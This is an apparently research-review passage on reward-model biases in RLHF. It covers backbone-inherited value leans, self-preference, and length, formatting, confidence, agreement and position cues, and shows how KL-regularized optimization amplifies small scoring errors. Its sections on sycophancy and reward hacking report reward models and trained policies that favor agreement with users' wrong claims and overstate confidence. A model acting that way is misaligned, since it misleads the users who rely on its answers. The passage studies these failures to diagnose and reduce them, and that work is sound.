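Base models and reward models could share a lean without one causing the other, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and training settings for both. They used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. They trained each reward model for two passes through its data, saved a copy every 1,000 steps, and ran the exhaustive token search on each copy.

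In the Skywork runs, the gap in agency and communion between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then stayed roughly stable for the rest of the 9,578 steps. The two models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based one raised its ranking of words like "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

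The source of the preference data made little difference, but more pairs made the final gap smaller, and mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs or more. This fits the linear example in the previous section, in which a strongly encoded cue dominates at first and more data gradually correct it. The gap may plateau because few of the Skywork pairs involve a choice between agency and communion, so the data don't determine which the model should prefer, but nobody has checked this.

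These runs isolate the backbone better than anything else in the two studies. The labels are the same, so they cannot explain the difference between the reward models. But Gemma and Llama differ in architecture, vocabulary, size, pretraining data and instruction tuning, and the runs do not separate the effects of these differences. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary from one run to another.

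Another limitation is that the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Full fine-tuning can change the backbone more freely and might need fewer pairs to remove the gap.

The figure of 100,000 pairs does not hold for every backbone. In an exploratory extension, the researchers trained reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These leaned toward communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. The gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and, if anything, widened. It was still present at 106,000 pairs, the most they tried.

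A large gap also remained in two reward models from Yang and colleagues, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their design keeps the part of the backbone that predicts the next word and adds a training term that preserves the model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this may also preserve the base model's biases. That seems likely, since the term discourages changes to the representation. But the two designs also differ in their preference data, and no one has trained the same reward model with and without the extra term to compare the gaps.

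### Preference for the base model's own text

A reward model might also favor text that resembles what its base model would write. Malik and colleagues tested this with 977 chat prompts and answers from eight language models. Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so the researchers had each reward model rank the eight answers to every prompt, then averaged the ranks. They grouped the reward models by whether their backbone was Qwen, Llama or Tulu, an open model family that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1.

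Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from the same family, higher than the other groups did. This bias was slight but statistically significant. Differences in quality between the eight language models cannot explain it, because every reward model ranked the same answers. The bias is relative to other reward models, so a reward model can have it and still rank another model's answers first.

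Training data could have produced the same pattern. The Tulu preference data include answers from a Tulu model, and reward models trained on them did favor Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork data did. But when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data, the preference for the base model's own text remained, so the backbone does have an effect, though a small one.

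Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured something related, which they call model-style reward sensitivity. They wanted to know whether a reward rises or falls as an answer becomes more typical of a particular language model. For a language model m, they took the log-probability of answer y to prompt x and divided it by the length of the answer in bytes, since different models split text into different tokens:

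s(m) = log P(y|x) / bytes(y).

Some answers are predictable for every language model. To remove this shared predictability, they subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other language models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the result and the reward for 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts from real users.

They did this for five reward models and ten language models. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Correlations with single language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Some were negative. For instance, one Llama-based reward model tended to give lower rewards to answers that were more typical of the older Llama 2 7B chat model (−0.21).

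Despite these numbers, the detailed results suggest that the reward models did not inherit their preferences from their backbones. All five had their highest correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whatever their own backbone was.

| Reward model | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correlation with the language model closest to its backbone |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
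| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.06 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | not among the ten |

The three Skywork reward models are the most useful for comparison because they share a training procedure but have different backbones. The correlation between reward and how typical a text was of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.19 for the Llama-based model and 0.17 for the larger Qwen-based model, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation between reward and how typical a text was of Qwen3-8B was slightly higher for the Llama-based model (0.08) than for the model built on Qwen3-8B itself (0.06).

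So the measure detects sensitivity to style, but it does not isolate the backbone's effect. Answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better on average or resemble answers that labelers preferred. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models could learn familiar styles from preference datasets, many of which contain text from the same few model families. Their result does not contradict that of Malik and colleagues, who compared answers that the base models themselves had written.

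### Base-model choice and accuracy

The choice of backbone has a much clearer effect on how often a reward model is right. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used the same preference data to turn 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, into reward models, and searched for a good learning rate for each. At the time, more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard had a Llama 3 backbone. Replacing Llama 3 with the best backbone of similar size raised the benchmark score by 3% to 14%. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models were consistently better than their Llama counterparts.

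Scores on many standard language model benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with the accuracy of reward models built on the same backbones. The study isolates the backbone's effect well, but it measures accuracy as agreement with a benchmark's labels. A developer who picks the backbone with the highest accuracy therefore learns little about which values the reward model inherits from it.

### Pretraining or instruction tuning?

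Christian and colleagues (2026) attribute the bias to pretraining in the title of their study. Their best evidence is that the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already have the same lean toward communion or agency. However, they trained all their reward models from instruction-tuned versions. A direct test would be to train reward models from both versions of each language model on the same preference pairs and compare the gaps.

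Later training stages probably matter too. In the experiment with 977 prompts, reward models built on Tulu 3 8B favored Tulu's answers more than those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did. Pretraining cannot explain this difference, because Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model.

The same is true of the failures that Malik and colleagues saw when they trained a policy with a reward model from a different line. Their policy was a version of Tulu 3 8B that averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before reinforcement learning. It reached about 60 with most of the Tulu-based reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, alone or with Skywork, but only 54.5 to 56.4 with reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

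Accuracy also depends on the training stages after pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues built a reward model on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B that scored 72.9 on RewardBench. One built on the Tulu version trained on example answers scored 84.2, with most of the gain coming from safety and difficult chat questions. Reward models built on Tulu versions with further alignment training scored lower, at 81.6 and 80.2. Malik and colleagues also found the pretrained model to be the worst starting point, but further alignment training barely changed their average score, which was 68.2 before it and 68.7 after each of the two further stages. They used a different benchmark and different preference data, so it remains unclear from these two studies whether further alignment training helps or hurts.

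It is safer to say that reward models inherit preferences from their base model than from pretraining, because at least part of the preference for a base model's own text comes from later training. Pretraining is the likely origin of the preferences for agency and communion.

### Is a value preference a spurious cue?

A reward model's preference for freedom or love becomes a problem when it affects scores where it has nothing to do with quality. The preference is not a spurious cue by itself, since "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer and a person could reasonably give either one. But suppose two answers give equally good career advice, one in terms of independence and the other in terms of family. If the reward model consistently scores one higher because of its backbone, a policy trained on those scores will learn that emphasis even though no labeler asked for it.

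Comparing the scores with human judgments does not show which lean is better. Christian and colleagues (2025) had the ten reward models score thousands of items from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between reward models but only 0.29 between reward models and people. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one Llama-based reward model ranked "Sports bra" first. Some disagreement is expected because the site's users are not a representative sample and they also saw pictures of the items.

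RewardBench 2 includes a test that comes closer to measuring spurious cues, using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the spread among the right answers is smaller than the gap between right and wrong. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined preference data, and their best model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6 on this test, compared with 76.4 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 60.6 for an early version of Tulu 3 8B. The backbone thus affects how well a reward model avoids arbitrary preferences, but the score also counts plain mistakes, so not all of the difference comes from such preferences.

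The agency and communion results are also limited because single words test reward models only narrowly. Policies write whole answers and preference data mostly contain them, so a one-token reply is unusual input for a reward model. Some of the top-ranked tokens suggest this too. After training on Skywork, the Qwen-based reward model's highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" prompt was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "merchantability", which is common in software licenses. The Llama-based model's was "groot".

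Christian and colleagues also tested longer answers in 2025, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps single tokens in a string to raise or lower the reward. The results resembled the one-word results in some respects, with code fragments at the bottom and words like "love" near the top. But they ran this search on a single Gemma-based reward model, so it could not reveal a difference between backbones. Neither of the two studies ran a stronger test, which would be to train copies of the same policy with a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model and compare the advice they give afterward.

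## Which surface cues do language reward models favor, and where do they come from?

Language reward models respond to an answer's length, formatting, confident tone and agreement with the user, and to the order in which a question lists its options. The direction of the bias can differ between models. One older model favors padded answers, while several newer ones penalize padding so heavily that they often score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Much of this comes from the preference data. The backbone probably contributes too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

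Fein and colleagues ran the broadest tests, using the same five reward models as in their work on model-style sensitivity. Two of them, Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B, have Llama 3.1 backbones but different training. The DeBERTa reward model, released in 2023, is built on the older DeBERTa language model. It scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, about the same as picking among four answers at random, while the others score between 69.8% and 89.4%.

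Bias toward surface cues is hard to measure because the cues often accompany real quality. A longer answer, for example, may contain more useful information. For most of their tests, Fein and colleagues therefore used questions with known answers, from grade school math to general knowledge, and varied the cue without changing whether the answer was correct.

### Length

Length was the first of these cues to be studied thoroughly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and had each one score groups of eight answers to the same prompt. The average correlation between length and reward was 0.55 to 0.72, depending on the dataset.

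To separate length from correctness, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model solve each problem in the math dataset GSM8K 100 times. For each problem, they picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words), then had the same model pad the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

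The DeBERTa model could not tell the original correct solutions from the wrong ones (49.5% accuracy), but it scored padded correct solutions above wrong ones 83.7% of the time. Padding lowered the accuracy of the four newer models. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so it scored a wrong solution of ordinary length above a padded correct one in 44% of cases. The Skywork models lost between 7.5 and 13.9 percentage points. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

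Some of the penalty may be deserved, since a small language model that triples the length of a solution can introduce mistakes. The penalty also does not extend to every kind of text. Fein and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended requests. Among answers to the same request, all three Skywork models gave slightly higher rewards to longer ones (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13). Only AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favored shorter answers (−0.06).

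Some reward models favor padded answers more often than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with human judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions had undergone the same kind of editing. They used 100 questions per feature and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. When the feature was length, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset gave it the higher score 60.1% of the time on average.

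The human votes were noisy, however. After the researchers removed ties, agreement on length averaged 71.9%, counting a two-to-one vote as 67% and a unanimous vote as 100%, which implies that only about a sixth of the votes were unanimous. Some of the disagreement between people and reward models on individual pairs therefore comes from people disagreeing with each other.

### Formatting

Reward models also respond to lists, bold text and exclamation marks. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang et al., 2025) showed that such preferences are widespread among models that judge answers and that alignment training can easily amplify them.

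In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured formatting bias using a benchmark of preference pairs. For each cue, they compared reward models' accuracy on pairs where the better answer had more of the cue with their accuracy on pairs where it had less.

| Reward model | More paragraph breaks | Fewer paragraph breaks | More exclamation marks | Fewer exclamation marks |
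|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 93.2% | 75.6% | 90.8% | 71.1% |
| GRM (Gemma 2, 2B) | 92.8% | 90.7% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
| INF (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 97.8% | 93.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% |

Even the 70-billion-parameter model was 7 points less accurate when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, and one group may be harder. The same comparison is nearly useless for bold text. When the better answer had less bold text, every accuracy was either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that this group had only a few pairs.

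Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by using rewritten pairs. The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. A preference for lists is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in a reward model, at least on the short questions in this test.

Jargon and vagueness are more troubling. People chose the version with more technical terms only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. The vagueness test compared answers that touch on many points with answers that explain one in depth. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three of the researchers judged these pairs because the questions required expertise, and they may have recognized which version was meant to be vague.

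### Confident tone

Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models favor high stated confidence regardless of how good the answer is, and that chatbots trained with such rewards tend to overstate their confidence.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models with two phrasings of the same answer, a direct one ("The answer is X") and a hedged one that began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last.

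All five reward models violated this order. Hedging only the correct answer lowered its win rate against the wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the others. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, it scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time. The one exception to the general pattern was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

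Reward models mostly prefer direct answers even when they can't identify the correct answer, though the preference would be reasonable only when they can. On the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the direct phrasing higher in 99.8% of cases when it ranked the answers correctly and in 98.7% when it did not.

The reward models did somewhat better with explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers and checked whether the label with the highest reward correlated with correctness. The rank correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and about zero for the DeBERTa model. So a reward model can carry some information about whether an answer is right and still penalize hedging almost everywhere. The hedging test used a single stock phrase, though, and "I'm not entirely sure" is odd above a grade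 school math answer. Milder or better-placed hedges might lower the reward less.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that reward models sometimes score a well-written answer that confirms a user's mistake above one that corrects it. People sometimes made the same choice.

Their results also suggest that a reward model can favor such answers even when it can identify better ones. They took the reward model behind the chatbot Claude 2 and added a conversation before the prompt in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. In best-of-n selection, this version picked more truthful answers than the original.

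Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, meaning that it gave the correct option the highest score. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X" to the user's message. When X was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

The DeBERTa model favored the user's wrong suggestions most often, at 63%, and favored correct ones about as often, at 60%. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored 99.6% of correct suggestions but also 58% of wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B did best, favoring 96% of correct suggestions and 24% of wrong ones. Results also varied by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B favored 12% of wrong suggestions on the questions with plausible wrong answers, but 51% on math.

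On questions of opinion, by contrast, reward models favored the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, but frequently in different cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts such as one that calls modern art lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more agreeable answer about half of the time, and the reward models favored it slightly less often. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

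### Position of the answer

Position bias usually means that a judge comparing two answers side by side favors the first or the second. A reward model with a reward head scores one answer at a time, so it cannot have this bias, but it can be sensitive to where the correct option appears in a multiple-choice question. Fein and colleagues tested this by moving the correct option through positions A to D and measuring accuracy at each position.

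They summarize the resulting standard deviations as 2% to 28%, but their detailed results range from 0.8 points, for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, to 27.7 points, for the DeBERTa model on math. The bias also appeared when they listed the options in an ordinary sentence. The DeBERTa model was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the newer models tended to do better when it came first. On math, the gap between the first and last positions was 24.3 points for Skywork-Llama-8B.

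The bias matters more when a user asks a chatbot to choose among several products or plans than it does in multiple-choice tests, which few people use a reward model to grade. A policy could learn to recommend whichever product or plan the user mentioned first.

### What the preference labels explain

Preference labels favor some of these cues, but often only slightly. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs. WebGPT, a set of human judgments on answers to general questions, had the lowest figure, yet the reward model trained on it had the highest correlation between length and reward (0.72).

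A correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes along with length, not how many points a longer answer gains. If a reward model learns little else, even a weak preference for length will produce a high correlation. The WebGPT reward model predicted human choices only 61.5% of the time, so it had probably not learned much else, and its high correlation may not reflect a huge amplification of the preference for length.

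Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward gap between the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. Where it became large, the reward model usually scored the longer answer higher, and in nearly all of its confident mistakes, people had preferred the shorter one. This pattern would be expected if reward training picks up a prominent feature before a subtle one.

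"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" removed pairs from three preference datasets until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. The correlation between length and reward dropped to about −0.1 for WebGPT and for a dataset of technical questions, so the labels explain most of the length bias there. For the third dataset, RLCD, it only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The backbone was the same Llama model each time, so it cannot explain why RLCD behaved differently. A language model wrote the RLCD pairs, using one prompt for the good answer and another for the bad one, and length may correlate with other traces of those prompts.

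Preference data can also teach a reward model to recognize who wrote an answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of a dataset, so that each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other 5. Memorization is the difference between the two groups in the average probability of the human choice:

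memorization = E[ P(y⁺ over y⁻) | pair in training ] − E[ P(y⁺ over y⁻) | pair held out ].

If the probability is 0.9 with the pair in the training data and 0.4 without it, memorization is 0.5. The researchers then labeled the answers for dozens of features, such as complexity and politeness, and used a small neural network to find which features predicted memorization.

In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model wrote an answer. The reward models learned to favor the writing of models that people usually preferred, then memorized the exceptions. This cue is spurious because a model that people usually prefer can still write a bad answer.

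By contrast, the reward models applied a preference for longer and more complex answers to pairs they had never seen, and they memorized the training pairs that went against it. In some of the most heavily memorized pairs, people had preferred a one-word answer. The preference for length is therefore an overgeneralized rule rather than a memorized fact, and it is likely to carry over to new prompts. All these reward models had Llama 3.2 backbones, so the study cannot isolate the backbone's contribution. Its results are also correlational, because the researchers did not change the features themselves.

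The evidence from labels that people prefer agreement with the user has become weaker over time. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset using 23 features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

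Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, added a check on whether the user was right. They used a language model to rate how much each answer agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In two of the three datasets, the answers agreed with the user equally in more than half of the pairs.

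Much of this preference is appropriate. In Anthropic's dataset, the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a correct factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Chatbot Arena is worse, with a difference of 23.4 points on invalid claims of that kind. But a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general even from a dataset in which people reward it only when the user is right. If most users in the dataset are right, rewarding all agreement can lower the model's loss, and few examples would correct it.

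### What the backbone may add

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that a reward model may inherit and amplify irrelevant signals already in its backbone. They make this claim to motivate a new training method, and the claim needs separate evidence.

One reason to suspect the backbone is that training labels sometimes don't predict what a reward model favors. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train their four reward models. The structured answer won 65.5% of the time when the other had no list, and jargon had a smaller advantage, at 54.4%. But length and vagueness correlated with the training labels about as much as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. The reward models still favored longer and vaguer answers.

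This doesn't prove that the preference came from the backbone. The sample covered only a small part of the training data, and in natural answers length correlates with features that people do like. The four reward models had different Gemma and Llama backbones but the same preference data, so they could have been compared directly, but the researchers report only averages across them.

The Skywork models of Fein and colleagues do allow such a comparison, because they share a training procedure. The table's first two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer is padded or hedged. The third shows how often a reward model favors a user's wrong suggestion, and the last shows the gap in math accuracy between listing the correct option first and listing it last.

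| Reward model | Padded | Hedged | Wrong suggestion favored | First-last gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 31% | 24.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24% | 7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43% | 4.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58% | 18.2 |
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63% | 37.2 |

For padding and agreement, training seems to matter more than the backbone. The two large Skywork models differ by 6 to 7 points on each, while Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B share a Llama 3.1 backbone but differ by 17.5 points on padding and 27 on agreement. The reversal of the length bias since the DeBERTa model also points to training, because the developers of the newer models tried to remove that bias. However, the DeBERTa backbone is so different that it could have contributed.

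Position is the best candidate for a cue that comes from the backbone. Preference datasets rarely contain multiple-choice questions, so labelers had little chance to teach a preference for the first option. Language models also have position preferences when they answer these questions themselves. On math, the two Llama-based reward models had much larger gaps than the two Qwen-based ones, despite their different training. But this pattern does not hold on the other three benchmarks. On one, Skywork-Llama-8B had no gap, while Skywork-Qwen-8B had a gap of 9.5 points.

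The penalty for hedging is about equally strong in all four newer models. This may be because their preference data all favor confident answers, or because their backbones all encode hedging as a sign of a poor answer. Comparing the models with each other cannot distinguish between these explanations.

These comparisons have other limits. The two Qwen-based models differ by 19 points on agreement, more than the Llama-based and Qwen-based models of equal size do, so backbone size may matter more than family. Fein and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each reward model, and the random-seed experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a second copy could behave somewhat differently.

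Shinoda and colleagues searched reward models for the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks and similar features, and found them mainly in the early layers. The backbone probably already had such neurons, because predicting the next word requires keeping track of punctuation and layout, but the researchers did not compare the reward models with their backbones before reward training. Even a neuron that responds to exclamation marks is harmless until later layers turn its activity into reward.

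### Judges that write out a verdict

Language models used as judges are sensitive to the same cues, and they may favor agreement with the user even more than reward models do. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge their rewritten pairs. The models picked the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed strongly from people's.

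The judges had to give their verdict before briefly justifying it, so the justification could not influence the verdict. A judge that reasons first can check the facts, which should help most when confident wording would otherwise hide an error in one of the answers. It should help less with vagueness or flattery, where there may be no definite error to find. The same model also produces both the reasoning and the verdict, so the reasoning can simply justify a choice that the surface cue had already made likely.

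Written criteria can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model on rewards from judges instructed to either emphasize or suppress these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is small given that the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. Still, asking a judge to reward empathy may also make the trained model slightly more sycophantic.

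## How does optimization turn a small scoring error into a large change in behavior?

Optimization amplifies small scoring errors because an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. A bonus that would barely affect a single comparison can make a rare behavior common. Averaging several reward models helps only where their errors differ, and reward models trained on the same labels with similar pretraining often make the same errors.

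### The exponential effect of reward

The formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, which Christian and colleagues used to compare base models, takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Now consider the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

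where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solve this for the reward and put the result into the objective, and π₀ cancels:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best policy.

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, this multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(d/β). At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a difference of one point multiplies them by about 22,000.

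In an invented example, 8% of the starting policy's answers are lists, and the reward model gives every list a bonus of 0.244 that is unrelated to quality. The rest of the reward has the same distribution for lists and other answers. When a list competes with an equally good paragraph, the reward model predicts only a 56% chance that the list is preferred. But at β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a list by exp(2.44), or about 11.5. The odds rise from 0.087 to about 1, so about half of all answers are lists. At β = 0.05, the share is 92%.

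The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50% increases the average reward by 0.10 points and adds about 0.61 to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of only 0.06 points at β = 0.1.

Best-of-n can have a similar effect. If any list beats any other answer, a list wins whenever at least one draw is a list. With 16 draws, the probability is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74%. This is the worst case, because a bonus of 0.244 decides the choice only if the answers are otherwise almost tied. If the rest of the reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, lists win only about 12% of the time. Even then, the best policy under the KL penalty still writes 50% lists, because the other differences in reward affect lists and paragraphs equally. A small error that is fairly harmless in best-of-n can therefore be serious in reinforcement learning.

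The derivation also applies to image generators, with images in place of answers.

### How closely training follows the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how closely real training follows it. They retrained a reward model to value headers, list markers and closing summaries more or less than before, then ran reinforcement learning 54 times on a small Qwen3 policy.

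They predicted the results in advance with an approximation that follows from the formula:

change in f ≈ κ · Cov( f, Δr ).

Here f is the amount of some feature in an answer, Δr is the researchers' change to the reward, and the covariance is over the policy's answers to the same prompt. At the optimum, κ is 1/β. In the list example, this approximation predicts a rise from 8% to only 26%, because it does not include the growth in covariance as lists become more common.

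The forecasts for the different starting policies agreed on 20 changes in formatting, summaries and lists of resources, and the covariance approximation predicted the right direction for all of them. It accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for a simpler forecast that used only the new values of the edited features. The two differed most on length, where the approximation explained 84% of the change and the simpler forecast 7%. Longer answers tended to contain more headers, so a higher reward for headers could also favor longer answers. A policy can therefore drift toward a feature just because that feature accompanies another one that the reward model values.

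But training stopped well short of the optimum. After 200 steps, κ was between 41 and 49, while the formula implies 200. In longer runs, a fourfold increase in β cut the eventual change in formatting by about half, rather than three-quarters, and had almost no effect on how fast the change began. Early in training, the learning rate and the number of steps matter more than the KL penalty, so the 50% in the list example is better treated as a limit than as a forecast.

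Short training runs can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues ranked six of the edited reward models by how much reward the policy gained without a matching gain in quality, and the ranking at step 25 had largely reversed by step 200. This reversal did not happen with reward models trained on more data. All of these experiments used policies with 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

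### Reward models that diverge under optimization

A fixed bonus for lists is the simplest kind of error. Other errors appear only as the policy changes and starts to produce answers unlike those in the preference data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes reward hacking as this kind of distribution shift. It concludes that even unlimited preference data may not lead to the best policy if all of it comes from the policy's starting version.

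In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this effect in their random-seed experiments. Their 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs but diverged under optimization. The researchers had each model pick the best of up to 64 summaries of Reddit posts, then had the others score its choices.

Among the largest models, the average summary had a reward of 0.67 before selection. Summaries picked from 64 candidates averaged 2.88 according to the reward model that picked them, 2.63 according to reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to those with other pretraining seeds. The gain measured by models with the same seed was therefore about 89% of the gain measured by the selecting model, and the gain measured by models with other seeds was only 76% of it. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 64, the gap between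 the scores from the selecting model and those from models with other pretraining seeds grew from 0.15 to 0.53 points.

Reward models from the same pretraining run tend to overestimate the same outputs. When scoring 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models gave the highest score to the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they did not, compared with about 6% by chance. In reinforcement learning, agreement between the reward models fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

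### Ensembles

If the reward models in a group, called an ensemble, make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of those errors. Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, which would make the median or minimum across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each preference pair close to zero.

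In one study, researchers built ensembles of five reward models that either had different pretraining seeds or differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used each ensemble's average score to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger T5 reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy. The chosen summary won 90% of the time with an ensemble over pretraining seeds, 87.3% with one over fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single reward model. In a dialogue task with 32 answers to choose from, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, in the same order. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the minimum, made little difference.

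The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share some errors with the models it was judging. The researchers therefore also used a prompted PaLM 2 model as a judge. Ensembles again beat single reward models on both tasks, but the advantage of different pretraining seeds was clear only for summaries.

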